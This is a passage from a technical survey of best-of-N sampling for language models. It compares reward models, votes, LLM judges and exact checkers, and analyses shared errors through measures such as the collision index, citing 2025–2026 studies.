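The reward model scores all N samples, and the rule returns the highest-scoring one. Scoring usually takes less compute than sampling, because the reward model processes a finished text instead of generating one token by token, but someone has to collect graded examples and train it. Unlike a vote, this rule works on free-form text and can pick an answer that appears only once.

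It can also pick a bad answer that appears only once. Suppose a model is right in 30% of its samples, and a reward model scores every correct sample above every wrong one, with a single exception. One type of wrong sample, which turns up once in a thousand, gets the highest score of all. The rule succeeds if the N samples include a correct one and none of the exceptional type, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.699^N:

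| Samples | Chance of returning a correct sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% |

A search through ten thousand samples almost certainly finds the fault, even though a test on two hundred random samples would probably miss it. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Iyengar gives the general limit: as N grows, the chance of success converges to the share of top-scoring samples that are correct, which is zero in this example.

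Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how the two effects of a larger N trade off. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let C measure how rare good samples are (1/p when samples are simply right or wrong). Once N is somewhat larger than C, the expected loss compared with ideal selection is at most about

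C/N + √(Nε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as it becomes more likely that a good sample is available. The second grows because a larger set is more likely to include a sample that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow with √N, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best N lies somewhere in between, and it depends on the problem and on an error that the user normally doesn't know.

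Their experiments show that the accuracy of the chosen answer depends heavily on the reward model. They used each of four reward models to choose among 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, choosing the top-scored sample instead of a single random one lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters). It raised accuracy by 4.1% with the 2-billion-parameter model, 12.1% with the 3-billion and 13.1% with the 7-billion. Larger reward models were not always better, however. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 41.7% and the 7-billion by only 21.7%.

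Huang and colleagues' remedy is to choose less greedily. Their method accepts a sample with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold, and a separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores. The method has a guarantee that does not get worse as N grows. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, it did about as well as taking the top score.

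Most reward models have another limitation when every sample is wrong. They learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a question leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the training does not set a score below which a response is unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that choosing the highest-scoring sample may then return the least bad of many bad responses. They let annotators reject all the responses, which gives the score a meaningful zero. In a test on writing film-review text, where the system could decline to answer, 70% fewer unacceptable responses got through. They did not test the method on reasoning problems, but the difficulty applies to any question for which no sample is correct.

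On a narrow task, a trained verifier can do far better than a vote. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a copy of Qwen3-0.6B to reconstruct the model's reasoning from a question and its answer. The copy then scored each sample by how probable its reasoning was, given its answer. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression combining four numbers into a target, selection accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 75.3% for voting. The model's coverage with 32 samples was only 91%, so these figures probably leave out problems for which no sample was correct. Countdown also suits this method because its answer is a complete expression, which shows most of the solution. A GSM8K answer is a single number, which gives a verifier much less information.

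### Combining votes and scores

A vote ignores how good each sample looks, while the top-score rule ignores how many samples agree. A weighted vote uses both by adding up the rewards of all the samples that give the same answer and returning the answer with the highest total. (Other versions weight each vote by the model's own confidence.)

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, combine the two in a different way:

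1. Draw N samples and score each one.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step many times (10,000 is usually enough) and return the answer recorded most often.

Only the first step uses a language model or a reward model, so the rest takes negligible computation. Setting m to about √N works nearly as well as tuning it. With 128 samples and m = 11, one overrated sample gets into about 8% of the random groups, so it usually can't win unless other samples share its answer. With m = 128, it would get into 63% of the groups and win every time.

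The method did better than taking the top score in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark. With 128 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and a reward model called GRM, the accuracies on MATH-500 and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, were:

| Rule | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 64.0% | 77.7% |
| Majority vote | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Weighted vote | 67.5% | 54.9% |
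| Majority of the Bests | 70.0% | 77.4% |

The weighted vote's result on CommonsenseQA shows that adding up raw rewards can go badly wrong. Majority of the Bests uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. But because it still takes a vote, if a wrong answer has the top score in most of the random groups, the method returns that answer almost every time, whereas the top-score rule would sometimes be right by chance.

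Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, use the votes as a filter instead. Their rule discards every answer that makes up less than a chosen share of the samples, then returns the remaining answer with the highest average reward. They reason that reward models are least reliable on answers the language model rarely gives. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, taking the top score gave 83.6% accuracy and voting gave 86.4%. The combined rule gave between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold.

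With 500 samples per problem, the lowest threshold, 0.3%, removes only the answers that occurred once, yet it accounted for 2.4 of the 3.8 points that the best threshold gained over the top-score rule. Filtering beat a plain vote by much less, at most five problems out of 500. On the 2024 AIME, the top-score rule tended to get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while the filtered version held steady.

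The filter fails when the correct answer is rare. In their theory, Di and colleagues set the threshold at three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which nobody knows in advance. A threshold of 1.5% would normally remove a correct answer with a probability of 0.1%, even if it appeared ten times in 10,000 samples.

### A language model as judge

Instead of training a reward model, one can ask an ordinary language model which sample is best. It may be the model that wrote the samples or a different one. There are several ways to ask:

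- **Singly.** The judge scores each sample in a separate call, so one round over 128 samples takes 128 calls.
- **In pairs.** The judge compares two samples at a time. Comparing all pairs of 128 samples would take 8,128 calls, so most methods compare only some of them, often as a tournament.
- **In groups.** The judge scores several samples in the same call. With groups of four, a round takes 32 calls, each with a longer prompt.

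A judge that writes out its reasoning can use as much compute per call as the original samples, so a comparison at equal compute must include the judge's tokens. A judge could also write a new answer from several samples, but that is no longer selection.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by having Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B judge their own samples. Each model produced 128 samples per problem on competition mathematics, programming tasks and reasoning puzzles. The best method scored samples in random groups of four and averaged each sample's scores over several rounds. Its peak accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's on mathematics and puzzles, but the methods reached similar peaks on programming. Across the six combinations of model and task, however, its accuracy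 levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

To explain the remaining gap, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs of one correct and one wrong sample. If the judge misorders a pair with probability q, they split the error into a bias, q², and a variance, q(1 − q). The variance measures how much the order changes from one run to the next. Averaging over more rounds makes the order more consistent, so q moves towards 0 or 1 and the variance shrinks. The bias remains for every pair that the judge keeps getting wrong. By extrapolating their measurements, they estimate that bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error once the judge has enough computation.

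Repeated judging therefore has the same weakness as repeated sampling. Averaging many runs will nearly always correct a judge that prefers the wrong sample in 30% of runs, but it makes the mistake almost certain if the judge prefers the wrong sample in 70%. Judging more samples per call does not reliably fix this either, since going up to eight increased the bias on programming tasks.

Iyengar proves a related result for judges that accept or reject. Suppose a judge accepts any correct sample in 90% of calls, a third of the wrong samples in 60% of calls, and the other wrong samples never. With p = 0.3, 66% of the samples it accepts on a single call are correct. Taking the majority of many calls raises the acceptance of correct samples from 90% to nearly 100%, but that of wrong samples from 20% to 33%, so only 56% of the accepted samples are correct. In general, extra calls lower the limit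 on accuracy at large N if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using several different judges may not help much, because a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

Better selection could help the strongest models too. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues report that going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

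#### Selecting or solving

If a strong judge picks the right answer, it may have solved the problem itself without much help from the samples. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two by running each judge twice on multiple-choice questions about videos, once with eight candidate answers from Qwen3.5-27B and once without them. Four of the comparisons on Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about short films, and one on TempCompass, a test of how well models follow events over time, came out as follows:

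| Benchmark | Judge | Judge alone | Judge with candidates | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| Video-Holmes | InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 58.9% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 58.9% |
| Video-Holmes | Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.3% | 87.2% | 79.2% |

The vote differs slightly for Muse because a few of its responses were missing. Coverage on Video-Holmes was 78.8%, so the best judge closed only about 3 points of the 20-point gap between the vote and coverage. Doubling the number of samples to 16 raised coverage to 82.5% but left the vote at 59.0%.

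The weakest judge in the table gained the most from seeing the candidates but still did worse than taking a vote among them. Only the two strongest judges beat the vote on Video-Holmes, and their leads are fragile. A judge sometimes names an option that none of the samples chose, which means it is solving the question itself rather than selecting from the samples. When *Selecting or Solving?* counts only picks from the candidates and corrects for multiple comparisons, the largest lead is no longer statistically significant.

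On TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by eight points when choosing among the eight samples, but it scored slightly higher without seeing them, so the gain over the vote doesn't show that it selected well. Running Muse alone would also have taken less compute. This was the only one of the six full comparisons with the two strongest judges in which the judge did better without the candidates. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did about one point better with them. If the judge is stronger than the model that wrote the samples, the results table should include the judge's accuracy without the candidates.

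Judging can also lower accuracy when the vote is already good. On VRBench, another video benchmark, the vote scored 91%, and the two strong judges lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 1.6 points. The section on self-revision describes an experiment with identical samples in which voting also beat judging on mathematics.

Weak judges also favor options in certain positions. On one benchmark with five options, Phi-3.5-Vision chose the first option 4 to 8 percentage points more often than that option was correct. For the stronger judges, the two rates differed by at most 1.4 points. Shuffling the options between calls reveals this kind of bias.

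### An exact checker

Some tasks come with a mechanical test of success. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, and a program can evaluate a Countdown expression and compare it with the target. The system checks samples as they arrive and returns the first that passes. In principle, the checker never accepts a wrong sample, so accuracy equals coverage as long as it accepts every correct one. Sampling can also stop at the first success. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.01, a budget of 100 samples uses 63 on average. If nothing passes, the system can report that it has no answer.

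Checkers usually fail because they test something different from what the user wants. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be a mistranslation of the original question. A test suite covers only some inputs, so it is an imperfect verifier with a small f. Even with a small f, most programs that pass are wrong when p is much smaller. If tests let through one wrong program in a thousand and a model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, only about 9% of the programs that pass are correct.

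This error rate also depends on which model wrote the programs. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass, as earlier researchers had reported. A false-acceptance rate measured on one model's samples may therefore be too low for a better model. When several programs pass, a second rule has to choose among them, such as a reward model or a vote over their outputs on new inputs.

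### Matching the rule to the task

The safest way to choose a rule is to try several on a small set of problems with known answers. They can all use the same samples, so the extra work is mostly scoring. Iyengar used pilot tests like this, typically with 8 to 64 samples per problem, to decide how to divide a budget among models, samples and verification. On new problems, the choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best one in hindsight. Every fixed rule of thumb tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

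| Kind of task | Rule to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, no verifier | Majority vote over a few dozen samples | The most common answer is wrong |
| Short answers, with a reward model | Majority of the Bests, or top score after dropping rare answers | The correct answer is too rare to survive |
| Short answers, with access to a stronger model | The stronger model alone, compared with its picks from the samples | Paying for samples that add nothing |
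| Free-form text, or code without tests | Reward model with a moderate N, or a judge that scores small groups | Over-optimisation, or a bias that more judging can't remove |
| Code with tests | Run the tests, then vote or score among the programs that pass | Wrong programs pass weak tests |
| Formal proofs and other exactly checkable answers | Exact checker, stopping at the first success | The formal statement doesn't match the question |

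## Telling whether the samples share one mistake

Shared mistakes can make a vote fail, so it helps to know how much a model's wrong samples agree. Measuring this directly requires an answer key, and without one there are only indirect signs to rely on.

### Independent samples can still agree

Samples repeat a wrong answer because the model gives that answer a high probability every time. Researchers often call these repeats "correlated errors", which sounds as if one sample influenced the next, but in ordinary sampling this can't happen because the model never sees its other attempts. A loaded die behaves the same way. If it lands on six 70% of the time and on each other face 6% of the time, two rolls match about 51% of the time, compared with 17% for a fair die, even though no roll affects another.

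Statisticians would call such samples independent given the problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* found both independence and concentration in its records of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation between sessions was only about 0.0007, but on a typical problem, 256 samples had only as much variety as 13 equally common answers.

Because the mistake is part of the model's distribution of answers, a new random seed or a fresh session does not remove it. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this with a quantity they call the truth margin:

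p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the success rate and κ is the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. Suppose, as on problem B at the start, that a model gives the correct answer, 40, in 40% of samples and 36 in the other 60%. Then κ is 1 and the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a vote over many samples picks 36. If only half of the wrong samples answered 36, the margin would be 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 and the vote would pick 40. Neither p nor κ depends on N, so changing the sign of the margin requires changing something else, such as the prompt, the tools or the model.

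Some shared mistakes seem to be present before the reasoning starts. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for a direct answer, then had it solve the same question with full reasoning. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, the direct answer was wrong on 42% of the questions, and the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning on 62% of those. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, it repeated 26% of its wrong direct answers. Some of this repetition would occur by chance on questions with few options.

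### The collision index

Althoubi measures error homogeneity with the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same wrong answer. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. The denominator counts the ordered pairs of wrong samples, and the numerator counts the pairs that match. For ten wrong samples split 7, 2 and 1, there are 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44 matching pairs out of 90, so C = 0.49. If all ten answers are different, C = 0, and if all ten are the same, C = 1.

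The index needs at least two wrong samples, and with exactly two it can only be 0 or 1, so it is most useful as an average over many problems. It also depends on the answer format. A model that guesses evenly among the three wrong options of a four-option question has an index of 0.33, while one that guesses evenly among nine wrong options has an index of 0.11. A value of 0.6 is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared mistake on an open-ended problem than on a multiple-choice one.

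The index alone does not determine which answer wins a vote, because it ignores the correct samples. If there are six correct samples and ten wrong ones split 7, 2 and 1, a wrong answer wins the vote 7 to 6. If the ten wrong samples split 5 and 5, the index hardly changes (0.44), but the correct answer wins 6 to 5.

Shen and Yao use a simpler measure, the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer, which is 0.7 in the first example. They applied it to 20 samples per question on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset of GPQA that most studies use. For many questions on which the vote failed, every wrong sample gave the same answer. Concentration was higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning. These figures overstate concentration across all the questions a model finds difficult, because they cover only failed votes, and votes fail more often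 when errors are concentrated.

For programs, the index requires another way to decide whether two samples contain the same error. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses feedback from the public tests as an "error signature", such as the failing input, the wrong output or the error message. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, group programs by the type of error Python reports. This is coarser, because two programs that both return a wrong answer may contain unrelated bugs.

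#### What the index misses

Chains can share a faulty step and still end in different answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 2026 AIME problem, which is to find the sum of all radii for which a circle centred at (4, 39) is tangent to a certain parabola. In all 32 samples, Qwen3-8B wrote down the squared distance from the centre to the curve and found its two critical values, 81 and 1,681. These give radii of 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Nine samples kept only the 9 and four kept only the 41. Another six kept one radius, allowed its negative as well, and added the two to get 0. The collision index of these 19 samples is 0.33, even though all of them left out a valid radius.

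The opposite error is to assume that samples with the same wrong answer contain the same work. One chain can reach the answer 0 from 9 and −9, and another from 41 and −41.

Usually, however, the same wrong answer does point to the same error. Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether pairs of wrong chains shared a basic logical mistake. In 94% of the problems, pairs with the same answer were more likely to share a mistake than pairs with different answers. This compares likelihoods, so it does not mean that 94% of matching answers have a common cause. Reading a few chains is still the only way to find which step went wrong.

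### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in size and training data, which makes it hard to tell whether reasoning itself makes errors more alike. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose users can turn a long reasoning phase on or off. The study compared the two modes in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, each with the same weights, prompt and sampling settings in both modes. Samples still included some working with reasoning off, averaging about 1,400 tokens, against 6,300 with it on.

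The test set contained 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, including AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode, and also from two Olmo-3-Think and two Gemma-3 models to see whether the pattern held more widely. This made 74,944 samples in total. The Qwen3 collision indices were:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
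| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning made no difference, ten rises out of ten would happen about one time in a thousand, but the comparisons are not fully independent because they come from only two sets of weights tested on the same problems. Taken individually, four of the comparisons are compatible with no change.

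A more serious objection is that the two modes fail on different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had two or more wrong samples on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 may be problems with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine remaining cases, by a median of 0.12. The tenth case, AMC at 32B, had shown by far the largest rise but was excluded because only seven problems qualified.

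The other models mostly fit the pattern. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models (counting each Qwen3 mode as a model) had a higher index than any of the other four. On each of the two multiple-choice tests, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with one of the others.

#### Fewer problems at risk

Reasoning also made the models right more often, which matters more for the vote. Voting can pick a wrong answer when fewer than half of a problem's samples are correct. On average, this was true of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction. The share fell in all ten comparisons, by factors from 1.4 on GPQA Diamond to 6.5 on AMC.

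The two effects roughly cancelled out. Voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single sample on MATH-500, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Comparing raw gains would have been misleading, because voting added 3.5 percentage points for the non-reasoning models but only 1.1 for the reasoning models, which had far fewer errors to remove.

Similar errors should still make voting less accurate on problems where only a minority of samples are correct. Voting found the right answer on 10% of these problems for reasoning models and 14% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), so Althoubi's data show that reasoning makes errors more alike, but not that this makes voting worse.

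#### Weighting votes by confidence

If a model were less confident in its mistakes, giving confident samples more weight could correct the vote. Althoubi tested six signals from the model's own output, such as the probability of the answer tokens, the length of the chain and the number of hedging words, as well as a fitted combination of all six. Testing these seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with plain voting.

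None of the 280 did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five passed the 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time. With eight samples, few votes are close enough for the weights to change the result, so the tests could have missed a small benefit.

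The meaning of a signal can also depend on whether reasoning is on. In the fitted combination for the 8B model, a high probability on the answer tokens counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on.

All eight models have openly available weights, and only Qwen3 allowed a comparison using the same weights. Votes over more samples may give different results. Althoubi also tested only the weighting of votes, so discarding low-confidence samples before the vote might work better.

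### Errors repeated in every sample

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning, which a separate language model checked pair by pair. The definition depends on these settings, since a higher temperature or more samples would sometimes produce a different answer.

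Tan and colleagues counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on short science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. Some errors may have changed category, because a wrong answer that a small model gives half the time can become one that a larger model always gives. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest it could be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

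They then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. The usual score for a detector, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the scores were:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
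| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier plus one for a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy could not have detected these errors, because it uses disagreement between samples as the sign of an error, and these are by definition errors on which all the samples agree. It therefore rates them at least as safe as any correct answer.

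The last row is Tan and colleagues' own method, the cross-model probe. It feeds the question and the first model's answer into a second model, trains a small classifier on the second model's internal states, and combines that classifier's score with the original classifier's. The idea came from the observation that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

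Part of the improvement comes from using a stronger second model. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's internal states. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also helped, raising the score from 0.83 to 0.85, so a different model can add some information even when it is smaller. The method requires labelled examples and access to internal states, so it can't be used with most hosted models.

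### When confident agreement is wrong

People often treat agreement among samples as a confidence score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

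On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, but GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the recorded results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. This comparison used prompts without an instruction to reason step by step. With that instruction, the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but in a smaller repeat with fixed versions, GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often and its answers were no more accurate.

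*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found a similar problem in two small models on the same questions. When at least 75% of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's accuracy was barely better than guessing and no better than when its samples disagreed, though the exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only 35 questions.

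Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of success on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, but raised average accuracy by 3 and 4 points, respectively. Average accuracy can rise even when the chance of success falls on most questions, because a drop from 5% to zero counts as harm just as a drop from 45% does, while the few large gains reached 66 to 70 points.

Bahuguna's results have no settled cause in the paper itself, and Althoubi attributes them to the effect of reasoning on errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was trained to reason at length.

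#### Why a dissenting sample is just as confident

Bahuguna also looked at samples that disagreed with the most common answer. In these samples, Qwen2.5-7B typically gave the letter it chose odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option, so its confidence offers little basis for discounting those answers in a vote or investigating them. The odds are probably this high because the chain has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. The letter's probability would then reflect the chain's conclusion and hardly depend on whether that conclusion is right.

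Across all questions, 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones passed a fixed confidence threshold. Within a single question, correct samples passed it slightly less often than wrong ones, and the difference was compatible with zero. Confidence therefore helped a little in telling easy questions from hard ones, but not in choosing among answers to the same question. The software-repair verifier that gave higher scores to easier tasks had the same problem. Bahuguna notes that an earlier method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, used signals that did distinguish correct from wrong samples within a question.

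#### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, samples can agree because the model tends to choose a particular position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA Diamond questions by drawing 50 samples with the answer choices in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. The majority accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29% when the order changed, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide and overlap.

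The models' choices often changed when the options were reordered. The majority answer was the same option text under every order for only 35% of the questions with the mini model and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only 15–16% of the time, whatever text was there.

The order of the options doesn't explain Althoubi's result as easily, because both Qwen3 modes received the options in the same order and the index also rose on problems without options. Reasoning might still change the strength of a model's bias toward certain positions, and only repeating the experiment with the options shuffled could rule that out.

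#### Agreement between models and between wordings

Different models share some mistakes too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15. Their general preferences among wrong options would predict about 5 matches. This result isn't directly comparable to the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because they counted every question that the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second model answered correctly, and their questions had no fixed list of wrong options. A second model often avoids the first one's mistake, but if it is also wrong, it may well be wrong in the same way.

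Rewording the question doesn't reliably break up a shared mistake either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of questions from financial exams and reports. Bahuguna reports that the models got about nine in ten right, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across versions. Of those, 78% were identical in every version. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

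Even so, agreement remains useful for ranking answers. In Althoubi's Qwen3 data, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96 when pooled across problems. Agreement is also a good reason to stop sampling, because samples that would not change the vote are wasted whether the answer is right or wrong. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus and found that it used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

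### Diagnosing a sampling log

Cai and colleagues argue that the remedy should match the kind of error, and a log of past samples can often show which kind it is. The log should contain the full chains, the extracted answers and a note of every sample that hit the token limit or gave no readable answer.

1. **Check the extraction.** A parser that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers makes errors look scattered. One that picks up the same number from the working of every chain creates a shared mistake that the model never made.
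2. **Calculate agreement**, the share of samples that give the most common answer. This needs no answer key.
3. **Count the correct samples and calculate the collision index** of the wrong ones. Both need a key or a trustworthy checker.
4. **Read several chains from the largest wrong group** and look for the first faulty step they have in common. If there is none, the key itself may be wrong.

| Pattern | Visible without a key? | What it suggests | What to do next |
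|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all samples agree | Yes | An easy problem or a shared mistake | Stop sampling and test the answer in another way |
| Answers scatter | Yes | A hard or ambiguous problem; a correct answer may or may not be present | Check the token limit, then use a verifier or a stronger model |
| None correct, wrong answers alike | No | A shared mistake, or an error in the key | Find the faulty step; change the prompt, tools or model |
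| None correct, wrong answers scattered | No | The model lacks a reliable method | Try a stronger model, or many more samples if a checker is available |
| Correct minority, one wrong answer ahead | No | A selection failure that a larger vote will make worse | Use a verifier |
| Correct minority, but the most common answer | No | Scattered errors | Vote over more samples |

If none of N samples is correct, p could still be as high as about 3/N, so the third and fourth patterns do not prove that the model can't solve the problem. The last two patterns are easy to confuse when the leading answers are within a few votes of each other. More samples will show which answer is more common, and the answer key shows whether it is correct.

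*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) defines similar categories with numerical thresholds to choose training examples for small models. A problem is "stubborn" if at least 60% of its samples are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong samples give the same answer. It is "inconsistent" if at least 60% are wrong but the errors are less concentrated, and "sporadic" if fewer than 60% are wrong. These thresholds are a reasonable starting point, but a vote can also fail on a sporadic problem, for example when 55% of the samples give the same wrong answer and 45% are correct.

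Without a key, the first pattern is the hardest to interpret, because an easy problem and a stubborn one look identical. Several inexpensive tests can expose a mistake, though none can confirm that an answer is right:

- **Shuffle the options.** If the winning text changes, the samples were agreeing on a position.
- **Redo the calculation in code** to catch a shared arithmetic error.
- **Ask a different model** without showing it the first answer. Shen and Yao argue that a model that sees a candidate tends to move towards it, whether or not it is correct. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong.

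Asking the model to check its own answers is a weaker test. When Qwen3-8B reached one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end, Shen and Yao had it choose between the two, unlabeled. It picked the later answer at least 95% of the time. In the MuSR cases where only the earlier answer was right, the model never chose that answer.

Anyone using agreement as a confidence score should first measure how often high-agreement answers are right on problems with known answers, using the same model, prompt and number of samples. If answers with at least 90% agreement are right 70% of the time on this test set, then answers with that much agreement on new problems of the same kind should get a confidence of 70%. The test set has to be fairly large, because with 50 high-agreement answers, about half of them right, the margin of error is still 14 percentage points.

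## Making the samples differ more

Removing a shared mistake requires changing the model's distribution of answers. Raising the temperature, varying the prompt, branching from the middle of a chain, or taking some samples from another model can all do this without changing the rest of best-of-N. Any of these can raise coverage if the new samples succeed on problems where the old ones nearly always fail. They can also help a majority vote, even without adding correct solutions, by spreading the wrong answers over more values.

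### The arithmetic of mixing

Suppose a problem has p = 0 for model A and p = 0.1 for model B. Sixteen samples from A never solve it. Eight from each model solve it with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. Only B's samples contribute, and 16 from B would have solved it 81% of the time, so mixing pays only when nobody knows in advance which model suits which problem. Say a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of problem, and the success rates are reversed for the second kind:

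| Samples | First kind | Second kind | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from A | 0% | 81% | 41% |
| 16 from B | 81% | 0% | 41% |
| 8 from each | 57% | 57% | 57% |

If B's success rate were 0.1 on both kinds of problem, 16 samples from B would cover 81% of the benchmark, and any sample from A would be wasted. The same calculation applies to two temperatures or two prompts.

Selecting these extra solutions usually requires a verifier. With eight samples from each model, the right answer gets 0.8 votes on average, so a majority vote will rarely return it.

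### Higher temperature

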